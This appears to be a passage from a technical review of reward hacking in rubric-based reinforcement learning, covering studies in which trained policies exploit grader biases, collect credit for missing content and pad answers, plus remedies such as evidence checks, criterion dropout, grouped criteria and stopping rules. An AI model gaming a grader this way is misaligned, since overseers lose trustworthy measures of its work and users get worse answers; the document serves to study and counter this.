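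In each of the four main runs, the gap and the reference reward had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97. Two quantities that both rise early in training will often correlate, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the reference reward's peak. However, this measure can't detect a specification gap, because it measures progress towards answers that follow the rubric.

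### Better by the rubric, worse without it

Even the strong grader did not settle whether the medical answers had improved. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's answers with those of the policy trained with that grader. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts. When it judged the answers without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent. These are the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7:

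| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This may be because the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. When the researchers had a model classify 12,956 criteria, 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation. Only 8.6 per cent concerned errors or other things to avoid. In the roof rubric, by comparison, the penalty for an overruled case makes up 4 of 14 points, or 29 per cent. An expert writing a medical rubric can list facts that an answer needs but cannot list every false or irrelevant sentence that a model might add.

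The trained policy changed as expected from these weights. It met 42.5 per cent of the criteria for things to include, up from 27.6 per cent, while its success rate at avoiding things fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

This analysis is correlational. As training went on, answers that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to be longer and to contain more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were incorrect did not rise. The policy may therefore have added errors mainly by making more claims. Establishing the cause would require training the same model on rubrics that give mistakes more weight and checking whether the decline disappeared.

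The judges in these comparisons were models, and their instructions may have affected the result. When judging without the rubric, they had to rate conciseness separately and to mark a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Doctors might value completeness more than these judges did. On HealthBench prompts, the panel's overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each setting only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between runs.

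### Biases planted on purpose

Real graders have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell when a policy starts to exploit a particular one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by adding known biases themselves. One grader scored each answer against the rubric. Another looked for a single irrelevant feature and added a bonus:

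$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{rubric}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a set format. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on each bias in two fields, instruction-following and health. They counted hacking as having started once both the average bonus and the feature's frequency among high-scoring answers passed set thresholds.

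The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. The timing depended on how the feature related to good work early in training. The researchers measured this with an odds ratio: the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer, divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. The three instruction-following runs that led to hacking show the pattern:

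| Rewarded feature | Early odds ratio | Hacking starts at step |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The three health runs with hacking followed the same order, although six runs are too few to establish a rule. If the pattern holds, validation before training will tend to miss the biases that the policy exploits soonest. A grader that gives extra credit for a phrase common in good memos, for example, will mostly reward memos that lawyers like anyway, so its agreement with them will look fine.

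Exploitation seemed to spread faster for features the policy could produce more easily. When the researchers asked the policy to produce each feature, it succeeded 66 per cent of the time with the set format and at least 95 per cent of the time with the others. The set format was also the only feature whose use grew slowly after hacking began.

Training on the unbiased health rubrics raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The damage did not always show up on general tests. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, the instruction-following policy that had learned self-praise scored 10.5, while the one trained without a bias scored 8.5. A fixed bonus for one feature is cruder than a real grader's preferences, so these runs are better evidence of how exploitation can develop than of how often it does.

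### Credit for missing content

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for an extreme grading error in which the grader credits a criterion although the required information or action is entirely absent. In one example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have check-ups and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met.

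To test how common this is, they took 1,000 training answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion but leave the general statements. Of the answers each grader had credited before the deletion, GPT-4o mini still credited 82.0 per cent and the newer GPT-5.4 mini 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the general statements and left the required content, the graders still credited 93.1 and 95.0 per cent, respectively. Deleting the required content therefore lowered GPT-4o mini's rate of credit by only 11 percentage points more than deleting the general statements did.

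A grader like this would give a roof memo credit for the controlling case because it refers to "leading authorities". In GRPO, that memo could outscore one that names the case but omits something else, and the update would favour the wrong memo. When Fan and Yoon trained an 8-billion-parameter model on HealthBench with each of the two graders, the training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger models fell.

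### Why cheap graders can look good enough

These results seem to contradict *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, in which 11 of 12 graders improved the largest policy's score on medical questions. The studies differ in their policies, their graders and how they judged the outcome:

| Study | Policy | Training graders | Judged by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* | Qwen3, 1.7 to 8 billion parameters | 12, most of them cheap | Three models with the rubric | Most policies improved |
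| Mahmoud and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | GPT-4o mini or GPT oss 120B | Three models with the rubric | Both medical policies improved, more with the strong grader |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | The same | The same | Models without the rubric | Overall quality fell |
| Fan and Yoon | Qwen3, 8 billion | GPT-4o mini or GPT-5.4 mini | Three models with the rubric | Scores fell |

Cheap graders are not always weak. GPT oss 120B, the strong grader in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, was one of the 12 in the other study. The smaller GPT oss 20B cost 8 cents per 1,000 medical answers in that study, and it agreed with their panel on 90.4 per cent of medical criteria, compared with 82.9 per cent for GPT-4o mini.

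The policy trained with GPT-4o mini also finished well above its starting point on the reference reward and HealthBench. Someone who tested it only before and after training would have called the run a success and missed the exploitation and a better version from earlier in the run. The falling scores that Fan and Yoon report are harder to reconcile with this result. Their policy was newer and may have had less to gain from training, but no experiment has tested that explanation.

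The kind of error matters as well as the number. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on short programming problems and reversed every test result for a random share of GRPO groups. Random errors like these weaken the average signal but don't change its direction if they affect fewer than half of the groups. With 20 per cent of groups reversed, the model scored within 1 point of one trained without errors, although the loss could be nearly 3 points given the margin of error.

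Those errors changed at random each time, so the policy had nothing consistent to exploit. When a language model predicted the test results instead, its errors followed patterns. The best score was 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Plesner and colleagues ran each model grader only once and can't say which of the graders' errors caused the difference.

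Other comparisons of graders also conflict. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter grader, a 235-billion-parameter one and a proprietary Sonnet model produced policies of similar quality. But the evaluator was Sonnet 4.6, which may have shared the proprietary grader's preferences. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained one base model with five graders on medical and science rubrics, and the results varied substantially. Developers therefore can't assume that a grader that worked for someone else's policy will work for theirs.

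None of this reveals a specification gap if the final evaluation uses the same rubric as training. A stronger panel can find criteria that the training grader wrongly credited, but it still misses anything the rubric leaves out. Even a different rubric may not help if it also mostly rewards answers for including things. Training with the strong grader raised the HealthBench score of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy from 0.21 to 0.31, but when the panel compared answers to HealthBench prompts without a rubric, it preferred the original model on 57 per cent of the 718 prompts that did not end in a tie.

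A policy trained with a rubric can still do well when evaluated without it. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a grader built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model produced a better policy than a larger grader did. People who didn't know which model wrote each answer preferred that policy to the original model on 72 of 100 examples. GPT-4o with the rubric preferred it on 80, so the rubric-based evaluation slightly overstated the improvement.

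Bansal also expected the training rubric's score to rise whether or not the policy improved, and so had two outside models rate the policy without seeing the rubric. Both rated the rubric-trained version slightly higher. But that policy wrote only short search queries, which leave little room for padding, whereas a legal memo leaves as much room as the medical answers that nearly tripled in length.

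## Keeping a proxy useful while the model learns

Different faults in a proxy need different remedies. A better grader can help when the policy exploits the current one, but not when the rubric leaves out the contractor's email. The model also learns nothing more from a repaired rubric once every memo meets all its criteria.

### Making false credit harder to earn

A stronger grader greatly reduced exploitation in the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, but it can be too expensive to use throughout training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained against GPT-4o mini and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for periodic checks. Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token.

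An easier step is to split criteria into single requirements. The roof rubric gives 5 points for the limitation period "including the later start for hidden defects", so a careless grader can give full credit for half the content. Two criteria worth 3 and 2 points would make that mistake less likely. However, a longer list has more minor points that can offset a serious omission.

Fan and Yoon designed *MetaRubric* to prevent vacuous credit for missing content. The grader scores each criterion from 0 to 1 in three ways: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there at all, and whether the evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three:

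$$\rho = \min(u_{\text{satisfaction}},\ u_{\text{coverage}},\ u_{\text{support}})$$

A memo that refers to "leading authorities" might get 0.9 for satisfying the criterion on the controlling case. But it names no case, so its coverage score and its credit are both 0.

The whole answer's rubric score also can't exceed a separate score for how well the evidence supports all its claims, including those the rubric doesn't mention. Three more scores measure whether the answer is relevant, coherent and free of padding, and the lowest of them can reduce the rubric reward by up to half. If the criteria add up to 0.8, the claims score 0.7 and the lowest quality score is 0.6, the rubric reward is 0.7 × (1 + 0.6)/2, or 0.56.

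One model gives all these scores, so it could make the same mistake in each. A developer could go further than *MetaRubric* by requiring the grader to quote the sentence that earns each credit. A program could then confirm that the sentence is in the memo, but it could not confirm that the sentence meets the criterion.

Between stages of training, *MetaRubric* also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy often misses, and it can reword one unclear criterion. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, removing the evidence checks lowered the accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard from 13.0 to 11.8, while freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it to about 9.9. The full method beat ordinary GRPO by 2.5 points, but Dr. GRPO, a variant of that training algorithm, scored 13.3. On PubMedQA, a medical test with an answer key, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 76.8 per cent with *MetaRubric*,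 70.0 with GRPO and 76.6 with another GRPO variant. The gap between *MetaRubric* and that variant is one question in 500, and each method had a single run, so the tests don't show that *MetaRubric* is better than changing the algorithm.

### Hiding criteria at random

Rubric Dropout keeps the same grader but makes its errors a less reliable source of reward. At each training step, a program leaves out a random share of the criteria and calculates the reward from the rest. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them.

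Suppose two memos each stand 5 points above their group's average. Memo A owes its lead to one criterion that the grader wrongly credits, while memo B is 1 point ahead on each of five criteria. If each criterion has a 50 per cent chance of being hidden, both memos lead by 2.5 points on average. But memo A's lead is either 5 points or nothing, while memo B loses its whole lead only once in 32 steps. In general, if the program hides each criterion with probability $f$ and a memo's lead on criterion $k$ is $a_k$, the variance of its total lead is

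$$f(1-f)\sum_k a_k^2$$

This gives 6.25 for memo A and 1.25 for memo B. Noise slows learning, so training should reinforce memo A's trick more slowly than memo B's broader strengths. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

They trained Qwen3 policies on medical and science rubrics from *RubricHub* and had both graders score new answers every 20 steps. Without dropout, Claude's score for the largest medical policy peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's rose to 72 per cent. The gap between them grew from 29 points to as much as 44. This table shows Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies:

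| Criteria hidden | Medicine, best check | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best check | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Hiding half the criteria (dropout) narrowed the average gap between the graders over the last 200 steps from 40.3 to 38.4 points in medicine and from 37.2 to 29.5 in science. Scores still fell after their peak, but more slowly. Stopping training at the right time would have helped more, since the best science policy without dropout scored 10 points higher than the late-training average with dropout.

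Nearly every setting had only one run, but hiding half the criteria for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy had two. Their late scores were 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The medical gains could therefore be due to chance, though the 7-point gain in science is less likely to be.

Hiding criteria at random works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50 per cent chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only one time in eight. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried hiding similar criteria together, which raised scores late in training by another 0.8 to 2.8 points in their main comparisons. Neither version helps with a specification gap, because a program can hide only criteria that someone has written.

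### Covering what the rubric leaves out

Penalties for errors and limits on length are natural remedies for the longer, less accurate answers that Mahmoud and colleagues found. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests several such changes on a 4-billion-parameter medical policy. It reports coverage (the usual HealthBench score) and appropriateness (the score on physicians' criteria kept out of training). One such criterion is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

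| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria scored separately and added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| The same, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| The same criteria in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score with the whole rubric in view | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

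Ordinary rubric training raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. The lower length limit shortened answers by 42 per cent but did not restore appropriateness. The new weights tripled the value of critical criteria and penalised needless tests, but criteria about needless tests made up only 2.6 per cent of the total, so this was a weak trial of penalties.

The paper attributes the problem to adding up credit across criteria. A correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care can earn the same credit as a reminder to drink water, and the reminder is much easier to write. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the ordinary policy wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

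Before training, ProRubric, the paper's own method, uses a model to sort the criteria into two to five groups, each covering one part of the task. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. For the roof memo, one group might cover the law (the limitation period, the controlling case and no overruled case) with a weight of 12, and another the advice to file with a weight of 2. A memo whose only error is relying on the overruled case would score 2/14, or 0.14, instead of 0.6. Among the three outputs used earlier to compare scoring formulas, its advantage would fall from +0.39 to −0.51, so GRPO would make the model less likely to write such a memo.

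Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's points if the answer makes a specified mistake. For the roof memo, a clause could cancel the points if the advice leaves the client free to wait for the contractor's reply. This can close a specification gap, but only if the model writing the clause includes the relevant mistake. Removing most of these clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, less than the variation between runs.

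In medicine, a single overall score did as well as ProRubric and is simpler to use. In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while simpler ways of combining the original criteria recovered at most 3.2. All the medical policies in the table still ended far below the untrained model on appropriateness, but a policy that imitated high-scoring answers, with no reinforcement learning, reached 66.3 on that measure with about the same coverage as ProRubric. Imitation lowered the model's score on the science test GPQA-Diamond from 41.1 to 36.0, whereas ProRubric raised it to 43.9. A developer should therefore try imitation before assuming a rubric reward is worth repairing.

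### Attacking a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for gaps in the rubric before the policy can exploit them. A model writes a seriously flawed answer designed to earn full marks. If the grader gives it full marks and a separate judge confirms the flaw, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

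For the roof rubric, the attacker might write a memo that meets every criterion but calls the contractor's email a binding admission of fault. The repair would be to add a criterion on the email's legal effect. A lawyer should check the flaw, because a judge model that misunderstands the law could confirm one that doesn't exist.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Rubrics that a model wrote directly picked the better answer 70.1 per cent of the time on average, and the repaired ones 77.1 per cent. When the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing an answer, the figure was 71.7 per cent. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer, averaging 4.7 criteria instead of 4.4 on one set of tests, so most of the gain came from better criteria.

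They also trained three policies on 2,000 chatbot requests. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that controlled for length or style. None of these tests tracked exploitation during training or used expert judges.

### Criteria that no longer separate answers

When every memo meets a criterion, the developer needs a new one. Online Rubrics Elicitation, which Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds criteria during training. A model compares an answer from the current policy with one from a control model and turns the differences into criteria. If the current policy has started adding irrelevant cases that the control model leaves out, a new criterion can penalise them.

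*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes only criteria on which all eight of the policy's answers get full marks. A model replaces up to three of these at a time with criteria that can reward a strength or penalise a flaw seen in the answers. The grader then rescores the same answers before the update.

They tested this on video scripts, with four runs per method. Fixed rubrics for each request gave an average score of 72.0. Replacement criteria that rewarded strengths raised the average to 74.0, and those that penalised flaws raised it to 75.8. In 78 per cent of the updates that penalised flaws, the new criteria gave different scores to answers that had tied under the old ones.

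Replacing a criterion can also hide a grading error. Suppose the grader gives all eight roof memos full marks for the limitation period because each says "special timing rules may apply". *RARE* could then drop the criterion even though no memo meets it. Before retiring a criterion, the developer should have a stronger grader confirm that the policy has learned to meet it. Essential requirements should stay in the rubric permanently.

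Favouring the criteria on which answers differ most is an unreliable alternative. Tian and colleagues adapted DR Tulu's evolving rubrics to scripts and got an average of 70.4, lower than with fixed rubrics. Yang, Guo and colleagues found that giving more weight to such criteria lowered the late medical score from 28.2 to 27.0. Both teams were testing a rival to their own method, but neither result supports using disagreement between answers to measure a criterion's importance.

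*Chasing the Tail*, a 2026 paper by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, focuses on errors among the best answers. Early in training, the roof memos might score between 0.3 and 0.6, so a rubric that separates poor memos from fair ones is useful. Later, when most score above 0.9, a rubric that ranks those memos wrongly pushes the policy in the wrong direction on nearly every update, even if it ranks poor memos well.

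The policy rarely writes excellent answers at first, so the method takes them from other models. A model compares two high-scoring answers, identifies what makes one better and adds that to the rubric. For example, two memos might both earn full marks, but only one explains what the client must file to stop the time limit from running. In tests by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, rubrics refined this way picked the better answer 74.0 per cent of the time, about 4 percentage points more often than rubrics written directly. The method depends on the other models' answers being excellent, and it won't add a criterion for a flaw they all share.

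### Scores from different rubrics

Changing the rubric also changes what a score means. Suppose a memo meets eight of ten one-point criteria. The developer then replaces two criteria that every memo meets, and this memo fails both replacements. Its score drops from 0.8 to 0.6 although the memo hasn't changed. *RARE* keeps the number of criteria and their maximum points fixed, which keeps scores between 0 and 1 but doesn't prevent this drop.

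A developer can measure the effect of each rubric revision by rescoring a saved set of old memos. The developer should judge progress on a separate, fixed rubric that is never used as the reward. The final rubric may also work poorly when used from the start of training. A new policy that Fan and Yoon trained entirely on *MetaRubric*'s final rubric scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 13.0 for the policy trained while the rubric changed.

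### Evidence from model judges

Almost all of these results come from one model judging another. Yang, Guo and colleagues correctly argue that a constant bias in the judge could not make its scores fall while the training grader's scores rise. But the bias may not be constant. If the judge penalizes long answers more than doctors do, its scores will fall as the answers get longer.

Judges can also disagree about whether a remedy worked. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two models, neither of which saw a rubric, compare ProRubric's medical answers with the untrained model's. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, the comparisons showed that DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers about two-thirds of the time, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's 80 per cent of the time.

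*RARE* has the best evidence from human readers. Five computer science students compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced them. The majority preferred the script from the model trained with changing criteria in 38 pairs and the one from the model trained with fixed criteria in 13, with no clear preference in the other nine. This is good evidence that the method improved the scripts for those readers, but they were not screenwriters. No comparable test has shown that any of these remedies improves legal or medical work as judged by professionals in those fields.

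### Deciding when to stop

A developer therefore needs to watch each run. A reference panel can score new answers about every 20 steps, first with the rubric and then without it. The first check should come early, because in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, ordinary rubric training cut appropriateness from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps.

If the self-internalisation gap stops closing between the planned blind reviews by experts, the developer can bring the next one forward.

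Penalising drift from the original model can limit what the policy learns as well as the damage training does. In the ProRubric experiments, a penalty strong enough to restore appropriateness left the policy close to the original model on both measures.

The developer should set the stopping rule before training, when nobody has a promising score to defend. For example, the developer could pause the run if the panel's score has not improved by more than its margin of error in three checks, and return to an earlier version of the model if experts clearly prefer it. This requires saving versions during training.

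Suppose lawyers compare 120 pairs of roof memos and similar work at each of three stages. In each pair, one memo comes from the current policy and the other from the untrained model. These figures are invented:

| Training step | Training grader | Reference panel, same rubric | Lawyers prefer the current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 64% |
| 200 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 60% |
| 300 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 45% |

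The training score looks excellent, but the panel's score stays flat after step 100, so the policy is probably exploiting the grader. The drop in the lawyers' preference from 64 to 45 per cent is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The panel's flat score can't explain that drop, which suggests that the memos are getting worse in a way the rubric doesn't cover.

The developer should stop training and return to step 100, because the next 100 steps brought no measurable benefit. The version from step 200 may be just as good, since a 4-point difference could easily be chance. The lawyers should then explain what they disliked in the later memos. If many of those memos treat friendly emails as admissions of fault, the rubric needs a criterion on what such emails mean in law. The developer should also replace the grader or add evidence checks, because the new criterion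 won't stop the false credit.

Training can then resume from step 100. At the next review, the lawyers should compare the new memos directly with those from step 100. If they still prefer the older ones, the developer should keep the step-100 model and end the run.
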